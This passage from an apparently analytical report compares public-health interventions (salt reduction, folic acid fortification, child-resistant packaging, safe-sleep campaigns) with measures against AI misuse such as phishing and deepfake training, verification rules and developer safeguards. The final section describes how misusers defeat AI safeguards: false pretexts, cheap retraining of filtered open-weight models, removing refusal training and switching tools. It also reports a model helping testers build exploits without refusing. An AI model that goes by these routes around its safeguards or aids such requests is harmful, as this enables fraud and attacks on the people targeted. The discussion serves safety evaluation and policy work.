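Even if everyone follows it, advice can reduce only the salt that people control. By one estimate, British manufacturers added 80% of the salt in the national diet and another 5% occurred naturally. People added the remaining 15%, about 1.4 g a day, while cooking or at the table. If every household had stopped adding salt, intake would have fallen by about as much as the English model predicts for mandatory reformulation. Shoppers could also cut their intake by choosing less salty products. A Finnish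 model estimated that if everyone did so, men would eat 1.5 g less and women 0.9 g less.

Advice may work better where cooks add more of the salt themselves. This could explain the success of a trial in China that taught schoolchildren about salt. Relative to the control group, salt intake fell by 1.9 g among the children and 2.9 g among adults in their families. The trial was among the better-designed studies in the review, and its effect on adults was twice that predicted for mandatory reformulation.

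Hyseni and colleagues could not pool all their results statistically because the studies differed too much, so the figures in the table are typical values from wide ranges. They included only papers in English, and they acknowledge that journals may have published successes more readily than failures. One of them, Simon Capewell, had argued against relying on screening for heart disease, and the team set out to test a ranking it already thought held for tobacco and alcohol. These limitations don't make the conclusion wrong, and in both trials and models, ordinary advice has a small effect on a whole population. The size of reformulation's advantage is less certain, because most of the figures for it are predictions, while most of those for advice are measurements.

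### Folic acid in tablets and in flour

Researchers studying folic acid have been able to count the harm itself. Too little of this vitamin in early pregnancy raises the risk of neural tube defects, in which the baby's brain or spine does not form properly. The most common are spina bifida, which can cause lifelong disability, and anencephaly, which is always fatal. In 1991 a randomised trial found that women who took 4 mg of folic acid a day before conceiving reduced their risk by 72%. European governments now advise 0.4 mg a day, which Bestwick, Huttly and colleagues (2014) estimated in *Prevention of Neural Tube Defects* reduces the risk by about 50%.

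Folic acid tablets work, but most women do not take them in time. Bestwick and colleagues examined the records of 466,860 pregnant women, nearly all in England, who had antenatal screening between 1999 and 2012. The share who had taken folic acid before pregnancy fell from 35% to 31%. Among women under 20, it was 6%. Even among women who had already had an affected pregnancy, it was 51%. Of the 16 women who had had two affected pregnancies, five took the tablets before the next one.

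Many of the others had evidently heard the advice. According to *Public health failure in the prevention of neural tube defects*, only 8% took no folic acid at all in early pregnancy. Over the same years, the share who started only after confirming the pregnancy rose from 45% to 62%. By then the tablets do little or no good against these defects, because the neural tube has formed by about the eighth week. *Folic Acid Supplementation Adherence During Pregnancy* (Licata, Scicchitano and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern in interviews with 421 pregnant women in southern Italy, of whom 92.3% took folic acid but too few had started before conception.

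In 1992 the US Public Health Service recommended folic acid to every woman who could become pregnant, and from 1998 the law required manufacturers to add it to enriched cereal products such as flour. Williams, Mai and colleagues (2015), in *Updated Estimates of Neural Tube Defects Prevented by Mandatory Folic Acid Fortification*, compared births in 1995–96 with births in 1999–2011, using data from 19 programmes that record birth defects. The 1995–96 births came after the recommendation, so they already reflected any effect the advice had had by then.

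After fortification, the rate of spina bifida and anencephaly was 28% lower. In the eight programmes that also searched for cases diagnosed before birth, and so missed fewer, it was 35% lower. Williams and colleagues estimate that fortification prevents about 1,300 affected births a year. In Canada, the rate of neural tube defects fell 46%, from 1.58 to 0.86 per 1,000 births.

European Union countries kept to advice, and Morris, Addor and colleagues (2021), in *Prevention of Neural Tube Defects in Europe*, report no material fall in these defects there since 1998. The comparison with America is not randomised, and the continents differ in many ways. But the American rate dropped immediately after the flour changed and then stayed roughly level for a decade. The share of people with too little folate in their blood serum also fell, from 30% before the change to under 1% after it. Coincidence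 is unlikely to explain both drops.

Morris and colleagues used blood folate levels to estimate that if the 28 countries that belonged to the EU in 2019 had all adopted the American policy in 1998, they would have prevented between 14,600 and 19,500 affected pregnancies by 2017, or 15 to 21% of the total. The lower figure assumes that a quarter of women were already taking supplements at the right time and would have gained nothing more from the flour. Several countries had no data on folate or on birth defects, so Morris and colleagues used figures from other countries.

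The advice did some good. If 31% of women take a tablet that halves the risk, and they started with average risk, the tablets prevent about 16% of cases (0.31 × 0.5). The British government expects fortification to reduce the current rate by about 20%, according to its guidance *Folic acid* (2026). On these rough numbers, fortified flour would prevent somewhat more cases than the tablets already do. It gives a smaller dose than the tablets, but it reaches women who never planned a pregnancy.

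Britain's scheme combines a changed product with advice. From 13 December 2026, millers must add folic acid to non-wholemeal wheat flour, according to *Bread and flour labelling and composition*. About 99% of British households buy bread, and Food Standards Scotland expects the change to prevent around 200 cases of neural tube defects a year (*Bread and flour to be fortified with folic acid*). The government still advises women to take folic acid tablets.

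Its scientific advisers had first recommended fortification in 2006. The main obstacle across Europe, according to Morris and colleagues, was concern that some people would consume too much folic acid. In 2000 a European Commission committee said it could not rule out the risk that folic acid would worsen nerve damage in patients short of vitamin B12. Morris and colleagues consider the evidence for this flawed. Geoffrey Rose had advised this sort of caution about adding anything to a whole population's diet, but Morris and colleagues estimate that fortification could have prevented almost 1,000 affected pregnancies a year in the EU during the delay.

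### Child-resistant caps and warning stickers

Small children swallow medicines and cleaning products that they find at home. Under a 1970 law, the US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) came to require child-resistant packaging for about 30 categories of product, according to its *Pediatric Poisoning Fatalities*. CPSC staff later estimated in *Child Resistant Packaging Saves Lives* that the rules for aspirin and prescription medicines alone had saved about 700 children. They adjusted for the general decline in accidental child deaths and for changes in how much of each medicine people used, because either might also have reduced poisoning deaths.

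Warnings have a weaker record. In New Zealand, researchers gave 583 families Mr Yuk stickers, which show a disgusted face, to put on poisonous products, and compared them with 543 families who had no stickers. *A controlled field trial of a poisoning prevention method* (1982) reports no significant difference in poisonings among the two- and three-year-olds. Parents did not label every poison, and children swallowed some things that could not be labeled. In a few cases, the sticker failed to deter the child.

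Teaching parents changes how they store medicines. Wynn, Zou and colleagues (2015), in *Prevention of childhood poisoning in the home*, reviewed 47 studies of measures such as education, free cupboard locks and stickers with an emergency number. In the pooled trials, families who received such help had 57% higher odds of storing medicines safely. But Wynn and colleagues found no good evidence that the measures reduced poisonings. Poisonings are rare enough that a trial with a few hundred families can easily miss a real reduction, so the measures may still prevent some.

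Child-resistant packaging has limits too. *Paediatric poisoning fatalities* credits it with reducing deaths from medicines among children under five by nearly 45%, but describes it as a way to delay a child until an adult can step in. More than half of child poisonings still involve a product that came in compliant packaging, though this is weaker evidence against the packaging than it seems. If every medicine had a child-resistant cap, every remaining poisoning by medicine would involve one, no matter how many others the caps had prevented.

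How adults use the packaging matters more. *Caregivers to blame for half of kids poisoned by prescription medications* (Contemporary Pediatrics, 2020) describes a study of calls to five American poison centres, which found that more than half of the young children who had swallowed prescription pills did so after an adult had taken the pills out of their container. A cap protects children without any effort on their part, but only if adults put the pills back.

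### Advice that worked

In the late 1980s researchers established that sleeping face down was a major risk factor for sudden infant death syndrome, the unexplained death of a seemingly healthy baby during sleep. Many countries then ran campaigns, often called "Back to Sleep", that told parents to lay babies on their backs. The share of American babies sleeping this way rose from 17% in 1993 to 72% in 2007, according to *International time trends in sudden unexpected infant death, 1969–2012*. *Cardiac Ion Channelopathies and the Sudden Infant Death Syndrome* reports that the American death rate from the syndrome fell from about 1.4–1.5 per 1,000 births in the 1980s to 0.5–0.6 in the 2000s.

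That is a fall of about 60%, roughly twice the percentage drop that followed flour fortification in the United States. *Sudden Infant Death Syndrome* reports reductions of well over 50% in most countries, especially in the first few years after a national campaign began.

The campaigns may not explain the whole fall in deaths. *International time trends* points out that the underlying causes of these deaths are still unknown and that other risk factors may have changed at the same time. Countries also differed in ways that sleeping position alone does not explain. In Japan, where 89% of babies slept on their backs in the late 1990s, mortality had been low in the 1980s and then increased. Still, the behaviour that the campaigns targeted changed greatly and deaths then fell greatly in many countries, which is strong evidence that the campaigns worked.

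The same parents changed other habits much less. A mother's smoking roughly doubles the odds of sudden infant death, but *Sudden Infant Death Syndrome and prenatal maternal smoking* notes that smoking among mothers had not changed when early studies found that changing babies' sleeping position had reduced deaths. The campaign did not mainly target smoking, so this is not a fair test of how much advice could have reduced it. But a parent can change how a baby sleeps immediately and for free, whereas giving up smoking means overcoming an addiction.

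Even the advice to lay babies on their backs never reached everyone. Bombard, Kortsmit and colleagues (2018) reported in *Vital Signs* that about 3,500 infants in the United States still died each year from sleep-related causes, a broader category that includes accidental suffocation. *Infant Care Practices, Caregiver Awareness of Safe Sleep Advice* found that the share of parents who always laid babies on their backs ranged from 96.7% in one Japanese group to 48.9% in an American one.

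Warnings about aspirin and Reye's syndrome were similarly successful. Reye's syndrome is a rare illness that damages the brain and liver, mostly in children recovering from flu or chickenpox. In the early 1980s, after studies linked it to aspirin, American health authorities warned parents not to give aspirin to children with these infections. From 1986, aspirin packets had to carry the warning. Reported cases fell from several hundred a year around 1980 to a few dozen by the end of the decade, though better diagnosis of metabolic disorders that resemble the syndrome may account for some of the fall. Parents who followed the warning could still treat a child's fever with paracetamol, which was sold alongside aspirin.

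Both campaigns asked parents to do one simple thing. The hazard stayed the same from year to year, so the advice did not go out of date. Parents badly wanted to avoid the harm, and nobody was trying to trick them into doing the opposite.

Folic acid shows that these conditions are not enough. Taking a tablet is simple, the hazard is stable, women who want a healthy baby are motivated, and nobody deceives them about it. Yet most of the women in Bestwick and colleagues' records started too late, because they had to act before they knew they were pregnant. For advice to help, people also need to recognise when it applies, as parents can when they put a baby in a cot or reach for medicine to treat a child's fever. The Mr Yuk trial shows a further practical difficulty, because parents had to label dozens of products and each one they missed remained a danger.

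### What carries over to AI misuse

The difference between a trial and a population applies to user education. If a course on voice-clone scams prevents 40% of losses among the people who take it, and those people account for 5% of all losses, the course prevents 2% of the total before anyone forgets what they learned. Researchers have to multiply a result from volunteers by coverage before comparing it with a check that a voice-cloning company applies to every customer.

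The salt figures also raise the question of how much of the exposure the target controls. The target of a scam controls whether to pay, much as a household controls the salt it adds at the table. The target of a sexual deepfake has less control, more like someone eating bread that a manufacturer has already salted.

Developer-side controls also vary in how well they work. In the English salt model, a mandatory 10% cut did no better than a voluntary one, because the effect depended on how much salt was removed from food. Voice-cloning companies can say they require consent whether they ask customers to tick a box or make the speaker read a new script aloud, but only the script makes it hard to clone a stranger's voice.

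Child-resistant packaging is only a partial parallel to the safeguards on open-weight models, because the people who defeat them can have different aims. Adults who take pills out of the packaging do not want a child to swallow them, so better advice or a better container could change what many of them do. Someone who strips a model's safeguards to make a fake nude image of a classmate wants the result the safeguards were meant to prevent.

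When manufacturers remove salt from bread, some people may add more at the table, but fraudsters blocked by a safeguard can actively work around it by opening new accounts or switching to another company's tool. Mandatory salt reformulation would still have outperformed short-term dietary advice after a fair amount of displacement, until 59% of the salt it removed had returned by another route (1.45 × 0.41 ≈ 0.6 g). About 93% would have had to return to bring it down to the level of a media campaign. The removal of poisonous coal gas from homes and the redesign of opioid pills are closer parallels to AI misuse, because some people were actively seeking the thing that had become harder to get.

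Adaptation weakens education as well. Advice to lay babies on their backs has stayed correct for more than 30 years, while advice to listen for odd pauses in a cloned voice works only until the cloning improves. Advice to call the relative back is closest to the sleep advice, because it asks for one simple act and does not depend on the quality of the clone. But a scammer may try to stop the victim from following it, and new parents face no such pressure. The man who rang Deborah Del Mastro kept her from calling her daughter for five hours.

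## How much training helps people resist AI-made deception

Phishing training is a closer test of what education can do about AI misuse than the public health trials, which tested advice that nobody was trying to defeat. Phishing messages are made to look like they come from a trusted sender so that the recipient will give away a password or install harmful software. Employers have trained staff to spot these messages for years, and a few have tested the training in randomised experiments.

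### The UC San Diego Health trial

In 2023 UC San Diego Health, an American medical centre, began sending more than 19,500 employees one simulated phishing email a month for eight months, using ten different emails in all. Employees failed a test if they clicked the link. Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025) analysed the results in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*. The centre had randomly divided the employees into five groups of nearly 4,000. Those in the control group who clicked saw only an error page, while those in the other four groups saw a lesson. The lessons were either pages to read or sets of questions to answer, and each type came in two versions, one with general tips and one about the email that had just fooled the employee.

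On average, the trained groups failed 1.7 percentage points less often than the control group, a reduction of roughly a tenth. The choice of email affected the failure rate much more than training did.

| Subject of the email | Failure rate, control group | Failure rates, four trained groups |
|---|---|---|
| Problem with a login account | 3.4% | 1.0–1.3% |
| Building evacuation | 11.7% | 8.3–9.3% |
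| Traffic ticket | 20.4% | 16.4–20.1% |
| Change to vacation policy | 31.0% | 29.9–32.0% |

Training cut failures by about two-thirds for the login email, which hardly anyone fell for anyway, but made almost no difference for the vacation email, which nearly a third of the staff fell for.

Few employees saw a lesson in any given month, because only those who clicked on an email got one, and about 10% of recipients clicked on a typical email. Over half of the lesson sessions ended within 10 seconds, and employees completed only 24% of them. The 1.7 points therefore measure the benefit to an employer of offering this kind of training, including to people who never see a lesson, rather than the benefit to someone who studies the material.

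Employees who completed an interactive lesson were 19% less likely to fail later tests than those who opened one and left. They may have been more careful to begin with. Ho and colleagues doubt that this explains the whole difference, because employees who finished a page of reading did no better afterwards than those who abandoned it, and more careful people should have done better there too. But finishing an interactive lesson took more effort, because employees had to answer every question, so those who finished one may have been more careful than those who finished the reading. Even if the whole 19% were due to learning and every employee finished the lesson, about a quarter of them would still fall for the vacation email.

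The centre also required a security course every year. Employees who had just taken it clicked about as often as those who had taken it many months before. This suggests that the course did little to reduce clicking, since any benefit would probably have faded over those months. Ho and colleagues cite studies in which quiz scores were back to their old level four or five months after training, and one in which the improvement vanished within a month.

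Most earlier research had been more encouraging. Much of it used volunteers in laboratories. In one such study they spent 15 minutes on the training, whereas the median session at UC San Diego Health lasted 10 seconds or less in all four groups. Randomised trials in real workplaces have found much smaller benefits. According to Ho and colleagues, *Phishing in Organizations* (2021) followed 14,000 employees for 15 months and found that those who got lessons after clicking later failed more often than those who got none. The same research team's smaller follow-up, *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024), found that training helped slightly, but that employees improved just as much if they only received an email warning of consequences for failing again. Much of the benefit may come from reminding people that phishing exists, which takes far less effort than a course.

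The evidence for reminders is also uncertain. In *Cognitive Dissonance–Based Priming Intervention*, Yeng, Fauzi and colleagues (2026) showed some staff at a Norwegian hospital a message about the conflict between knowing the risks of phishing and clicking anyway. In a simulated attack afterward, 44% of them clicked, compared with 65% of a control group. The two groups had only 32 and 34 people, so the difference could easily be chance. Among the 753 employees outside the experiment, 53% clicked, which suggests that the control group was unusually susceptible.

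### AI-written messages and older targets

The San Diego trial did not test AI-written messages, which can be fluent and tailored to the recipient. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) tested emails that a language model wrote using people's public social media posts. Participants found these emails less suspicious than ordinary phishing samples, and the more personal an email seemed, the less they suspected it. *Engineered Persuasion* (2026) also found that personal details made people more inclined to click. But people often distrusted requests to verify an account or send a document, even when the message looked professional. Teaching people to examine the request may therefore work better against AI-written messages than teaching them to check spelling and tone, though neither study tested training.

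Qu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing User Resilience Against AI-Augmented Phishing*, did test training designed for AI-era attacks. They randomly assigned 51 students to the researchers' own personalised lessons, a commercial course or no training. After half an hour, the students took a multiple-choice quiz, on which the groups averaged 93, 85 and 82 respectively. The quiz shows that the students had learned the material, but the San Diego results are a reason not to assume that they would click on fewer phishing links at work months later.

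One trial measured older people's real behaviour, although it involved scams by post. DeLiema, Brannock and colleagues (2024), in *A FRAUD AWARENESS MAIL CAMPAIGN SIGNIFICANTLY REDUCES RATES OF REVICTIMIZATION*, randomly assigned older Americans who had paid mail scammers to receive one warning letter, that letter plus five more mailings, or nothing. The letter told them that they had paid a scammer and might be targeted again. Over the next four months, postal inspectors checked intercepted mail for new payments from the same addresses. One letter cut the rate of repeat victimisation by 8.6%, and six mailings cut it by 22.4%.

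This is a better result than the San Diego trial's, perhaps because the letters went only to people who had already lost money, the inspectors knew where to find them, and new mailings arrived every two weeks. A scam that arrives by post also leaves the target time to remember a warning, which a caller with a cloned voice would not. A broader course may help less with scams. *Ability to Detect Digital Risks* reports that a digital-safety course for older adults mainly improved their ability to identify misinformation.

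### Training people to spot AI-made images

Geissler, Robertson and Feuerriegel (2025), in *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment*, compared five short lessons on recognising AI-made images. The researchers randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to one of the lessons or to none. The text lesson described common flaws, such as merged fingers, impossible reflections and illegible lettering. The visual lesson added an example of each. The other three were a game of spotting the flaws, practice with feedback, and an explanation of how image generators work. Participants then judged whether ten AI-made images and five photographs were real, and about 70% returned two weeks later to judge a new set.

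| Lesson | AI-made images identified, same day | AI-made images identified, two weeks later | Real images identified, same day |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.3% | 63.5% | 84.0% |
| Text | 68.8% | 68.1% | 83.0% |
| Visual | 74.3% | 68.4% | 80.0% |
| Game | 65.7% | 61.5% | 81.4% |
| Feedback | 60.0% | 63.6% | 84.3% |
| How generators work | 64.5% | 64.0% | 84.0% |

Only the text and visual lessons clearly helped. The visual lesson's advantage fell from 13 points on the day of the lesson to 4.9 points two weeks later. By then, none of the lessons had a statistically significant effect, though the follow-up had fewer participants and could have missed a small one.

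The lessons may have made people more suspicious of real images, although Geissler and colleagues conclude otherwise. People who took the visual lesson scored 4 points lower than the control group at recognising real photographs. Given the margin of error, the true effect could range from a gain of about 1 point to a loss of about 9. The tests meant to rule out a meaningful loss were inconclusive for all five lessons.

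A small loss of accuracy on real photographs matters because most of the photographs people see are real. Suppose someone looks at 1,000 images, 50 of them AI-made, and performs as the same-day results suggest. The visual lesson would help them catch 37 of the fakes instead of 31. They would also wrongly doubt 190 real photographs instead of 152, or about six more for each extra fake caught.

Professionals may do better with a longer session. Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination*, tested 32 US government analysts in 2024, before and after a 30-minute presentation by an expert. Overall accuracy rose 9 percentage points from 72%, mainly because the share of real images they recognised rose by 14 points. With so few analysts, the gain on real images could have been as small as 1 point or as large as 28. The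 study had no untrained group for comparison, so practice may explain some of the improvement, although Geissler and colleagues found no sign that taking their test once made untrained people better at it.

### False suspicion and outdated flaws

People can catch more fakes by calling more images fake, without getting better at telling fakes from real images. Someone who calls every image fake will catch every fake but get every real photograph wrong. Researchers therefore measure sensitivity, which is how well people distinguish fake images from real ones, separately from bias towards one answer.

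Gray, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Training human super-recognizers’ detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces*, tested a five-minute lesson on flaws in AI-made faces, such as a tooth in the middle of the mouth. Ordinary adults who took the lesson identified 51% of the AI-made faces, compared with 31% for an untrained group. Untrained people did worse than chance because the AI-made faces often looked more real to them than the real ones did, and the lesson only raised people's ability to tell the two apart to about the level of guessing. It also made them more willing to call any face fake. Super-recognisers, who have an exceptional ability to recognise faces, improved from 41% to 64% and did reliably better than chance.

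Kamali and colleagues describe other training with the same side effect. In one study, participants identified almost 20 percentage points more of the AI-made faces but 5 points fewer of the real ones. One likely reason is that real photographs can have the features people are taught to distrust. Geissler and colleagues told participants that fakes often have glossy skin and look like magazine pictures, which is also true of many professional portraits. The analysts' training included a warning against relying on any single clue, and examples of patterns in seven real images as well as 50 AI-made ones. This may be why it improved their judgement of real photographs, but the experiment did not compare it with training that left out the warning and the real examples.

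Lessons about flaws also go out of date. Gray and colleagues point out that their training depends on the images containing visible errors. They used a newer face generator than most earlier studies did, and their untrained participants did worse. Developers have reason to fix merged fingers and garbled lettering, since ordinary customers dislike them too. A person who still expects those errors may trust a fake because its hands look right. The two-week results therefore understate the problem, because they show only how much people forgot, and in practice the fakes also improve.

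### Listening for a cloned voice

Training people to recognise AI voices has produced weaker results than training them to recognise AI images. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech*, tested whether 30 listeners could tell human speech from AI clones of the same speakers, before and after 12 minutes of training on recordings labelled "human" or "AI". The second test used new sentences. The listeners remained poor at telling the two apart, and their slight improvement was not statistically significant. After training, they called more of the speech AI-generated. They may have learned only that two-thirds of the recordings were AI-made, which would not help them with real calls.

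After the training, the listeners' brains did respond differently to human and AI speech, which they had not done before. Yang and colleagues take this as a sign that better training might teach people to use differences their hearing already registers, but for now that is only a hope. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) concludes that short lessons about telltale sounds can bring modest gains but do not close the gap.

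Without training, people are poor at recognizing AI-generated voices. *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2025) found that listeners correctly identified a voice as AI-generated only about 60% of the time. *Can You Tell It's AI?* (Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 participants on short scam scripts read by either people or generic AI voices. They were right 37.5% of the time, worse than guessing. They relied on pauses, filler words and emotion, all of which the AI voices also had. The study is small, but it suggests that telling people to listen for natural-sounding hesitation as a sign of a human speaker could do harm.

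The largest of these studies, *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (Müller and Choong, 2026), analysed 35,532 judgements from 1,768 people who played an online game of telling real speech from fake. Players were told the correct answer after each clip. Their accuracy rose from 67% in the first five rounds to 71% after the fifteenth, and stopped improving after about 20 rounds. They recognised 71.2% of the fakes, nearly the same as players of a similar game in 2021, but only 64.1% of the real recordings, down from 72.7% in the earlier game.

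Müller and Choong interpret this as growing distrust of real speech. The players chose to take part and were not the same people in both years, so the change may partly reflect who played. The stable figure for fakes is also misleading, because the 2026 game included many older systems that are easy to spot. Players caught only 61.3% of the clips from commercial voice services, which are among the easiest for a scammer to use. An automatic detector was correct about 94.5% of the time overall, though such detectors often do badly on systems they were not trained on. One of the researchers works for a company that sells synthetic voices.

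These experiments used voices the listeners did not know. *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* suggests that a clone may be less convincing to someone who knows the speaker well. Deborah Del Mastro knew her daughter's voice well and was still deceived, but she heard only a few distressed sentences. A mother listening calmly to a longer recording might do better.

Kamali and colleagues report that people have generally found fake videos easier to detect than fake still faces, probably because they notice unnatural movement. Geissler and colleagues summarise research on training with video, which found that both general and deepfake-specific tips made fake videos less credible to viewers. Even so, a live video call deceived the Hong Kong finance worker.

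### What repeated attempts do to a small gain

A scammer who fails can try again. If a person has a probability *p* of falling for each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance of falling for at least one of *n* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

Someone who fails 10% of the time has a 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, chance of resisting all ten of ten attempts, and therefore a 65% chance of failing at least once. If training lowers the failure rate to 8%, a reduction roughly the size of the San Diego effect, the chance of failing at least once in ten attempts is still 57%.

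| Number of attempts | Fails at least once, 10% per attempt | Fails at least once, 8% per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 8% |
| 10 | 65% | 57% |
| 25 | 93% | 88% |
| 50 | 99% | 98% |

Training cuts the risk from a single attempt by 20%, but the risk over ten attempts by only 13%, and it makes almost no difference over 50. The same arithmetic applies to an organisation where 50 employees each receive one email and the attacker needs only one stolen password to get in.

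Small gains from training help more against fraud on many households than against a break-in where the attacker needs only one success. When 50 households each receive one scam call, every success does separate damage, so the total harm depends on the number of victims. If training cuts each household's chance of being deceived by 20%, the expected number of victims also falls by 20%, from five to four.

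Some people are more easily deceived than others, so real attempts to deceive the same person are not independent. Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Bad Email Habits*, studied 17 simulated phishing campaigns at an American university between 2016 and 2020. Employees who had clicked on one email clicked on the next 20% of the time, compared with 9% for those who hadn't. Most of that gap came from lasting differences between people rather than from the earlier click itself.

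This clustering makes the formula overstate how many people will eventually be deceived. If one person in ten always clicked and everyone else never did, ten attempts would still deceive only 10% of people. The San Diego figures lie between this extreme and full independence, but much closer to independence. Employees there clicked on 12.7% of the emails they received. With seven or eight emails each, about 64% of them would have failed at least once if clicks were independent, and 56% actually did. Only 9.7% had failed in the first month, so an employer that trained only that group would have missed most of those who failed later.

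### Rules that do not depend on recognising a fake

A verification rule replaces the judgement about whether a voice or message is real with a fixed action, such as ringing the person back on a number you already have before sending any money. To avoid relying on that judgement, the rule has to cover every urgent transfer, not just those that seem suspicious, because a good fake prevents people from recognising that something is wrong. The Hong Kong worker was suspicious at first, but the video call reassured him. A rule covering every urgent transfer would still have required him to ring a known number.

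Rules such as always calling back to verify a request also reduce the harm from false suspicion, because the call takes only a minute or two when the request is real.

A family rule to hang up and call the relative back could prevent many losses to scam calls. Suppose a household would otherwise fall for 10% of these calls, and remembers the rule often enough to prevent 60% of those failures. It would then fall for 4% of calls, and its chance of at least one loss in ten independent calls would drop from 65% to 34%. The 60% is invented, and the real figure depends on whether people remember the rule under pressure and whether the relative answers the phone.

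The best support for concrete instructions comes from Hydari and colleagues, although they studied reporting instead of calling back. They found that employees who clicked on one email were more likely to click on the next, even after allowing for lasting differences between employees. This extra risk largely disappeared when the page shown after a click explained how to report suspicious messages, or when it appealed to emotion. It grew slightly when the page pointed out the warning signs in the email. This fits the idea that teaching people what to do helps them more than teaching them what to look for. But each of the 17 emails had its own page, so differences between the emails could explain some of the result.

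LaRubbio, Lanter and colleagues (2025), in *Intergenerational Support for Deepfake Scams Targeting Older Adults*, held focus groups with 37 people aged 65 and over about deepfake calls from supposed relatives in trouble. Participants often relied on people they trusted to help them detect scams, but the study did not measure how many scams this stopped.

Checking does not always help. Kamali and colleagues cite research in which people who searched online to check a false news story sometimes became more likely to believe it. Phoning the person a scammer is impersonating should be safer than searching because it checks with that person directly, provided the number doesn't come from the suspicious message.

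For phishing, software can apply the rule so nobody has to remember it. UC San Diego's *Cybersecurity Training Programs Don’t Prevent Employees from Falling for Phishing Scams* reports that the researchers would rather employers spend money on two-factor login and password managers that work only on the correct website. If an employee believes the vacation email and clicks through to a copy of the login page, the password manager does not fill in the password. With two-factor login, a stolen password is not enough to get in. Both measures protect accounts even when people have been completely fooled, but they would not have helped Del Mastro, who was sending her own money.

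## How well developer controls resist users who hide their purpose

People who want to misuse an AI product can lie about their purpose. For example, an extortionist who wants a recording of a terrified daughter can describe it as a scene for a radio play. Whether a developer's control stops such a user depends on what information the control uses, which differs between layers of safeguards.

| Layer | What it works from | How a user can defeat it | After the developer publishes the weights |
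|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering of training data | Documents, before the model exists | Supply the missing material, or retrain the model on it | Remains, but retraining can undo it |
| Refusal training | The conversation so far | Disguise the purpose | Remains, but is cheap to remove |
| Filters on requests and outputs | Each request and answer | Disguise the request or the answer | Whoever runs the model can switch them off |
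| Account monitoring and bans | Everything an account has done | Spread the work over several accounts | Gone |
| Limits on product features | The type of request, whoever makes it | Find a product without the limit | Gone |

### Filtering the training data

Filtering training data does not require anyone to judge the user's purpose. If a model never learned how to do something, users can't get its help by lying about why they want it. But the developer has to decide in advance which knowledge is too dangerous to include, and honest users lose it as well.

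The Chinese company Moonshot AI used this approach for Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model launched in October 2026. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data and then tested how often the model could exploit real software flaws. The model solved 81% of the tasks, compared with 90.5% for a version trained with that material. The previous model, Kimi K3, had solved 33.3%.

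On this test, filtering removed about a tenth of the model's hacking ability, while the rest of the new training had more than doubled it. One likely reason for the small effect is that hacking draws on the same knowledge as ordinary programming, at which K3.1 Pro nearly matches the best American models. Attackers may not have lost any ability at all, because they could use another open-weight model, DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, which scored 85.7% on the same test.

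Filtering has worked better on a narrower subject. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) trained language models from scratch after removing text on "dual-use" biology, which can serve both medicine and weapons. A keyword list and a program that recognises high-risk text together removed 8–9% of the data, according to the University of Oxford (2025). The filtered models did as well as unfiltered ones on standard tasks. They also stayed poor at dual-use biology after 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) about it.

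Other filtered models have been easy to retrain. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, studied models trained on protein sequences instead of text. Leaving viral proteins out of the training data made the models worse at predicting how such proteins behave, while largely preserving their performance on other proteins. Filtering had a greater effect on larger models. But further training on the missing virus families restored the lost performance, and the computing cost only about $80 even for the largest model.

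The two studies tested different kinds of knowledge in different kinds of model, so one does not refute the other. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published the protein study and still counts filtering among the most promising safeguards for open-weight models. AISI's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) explains that undoing filtering often takes much more computing than undoing refusal training. Even so, undoing it in the protein models cost less than a pair of shoes for someone who had the right sequences. Filtering also doesn't stop a user from giving the model a document that contains the removed information.

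### Refusal training

Models trained to refuse harmful requests can judge those requests only by the conversation, and some models refuse very little even when users are open about what they want. British and American government testers found that Kimi K3 helped them develop software exploits and carry out offensive cyber operations without refusing, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

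*Evaluation of Generative Artificial Intelligence Safeguards* (2026) tested ten image generators with prompts on five themes harmful to public health, such as vaping as a healthy habit or drinking as safe during pregnancy. Each generator received ten versions of each prompt twice, for 1,000 submissions across all ten. The generators produced a potentially harmful image 52% of the time. This rate varied less by theme (43% to 64%) than by generator (0% for ChatGPT to 98% for Reve). Of the two video generators tested, Sora produced harmful results for 52% of prompts and Flow for 30%.

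The 52% average describes few people's experience. Someone who used only ChatGPT would have got none of these images, but could have got nearly all of them by switching to Reve. The rates also don't measure who would have believed the pictures. A generator that refuses all of them may also refuse a teacher who wants an example of misleading advertising.

Training also shapes how a chatbot answers people in distress, who usually have less reason to hide what they mean. A flat refusal would often be a bad answer, so developers train models to respond with care and suggest where to find help. In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*, OpenAI (2025) tested one such change on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm. The updated model met the company's standards in 91% of them, compared with 77% for the previous version.

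Failures fell from 23% to 9%, a cut of about 60%, and every user got the new version without having to learn anything. However, OpenAI set the standard and did the scoring, and better answers on a test do not necessarily mean less harm to users. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute cites reports that long conversations can weaken a model's safety training, and a distressed person may talk to a chatbot for hours.

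### Filters on requests and outputs

A filter runs separately from the model, so it can catch an answer that the model should have refused. Developers now commonly combine several layers of safeguards, a practice that the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls defence-in-depth.

When the biosecurity group SecureBio tested OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra before its release in November 2026, one layer of safeguards made up for weakness in another. An early version with the biology filters switched off rarely refused requests for help evading the checks that companies run on synthetic DNA orders, but the model refused every time with all its safeguards on. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) adds that OpenAI then supplied a version that refused every such request even without the filters.

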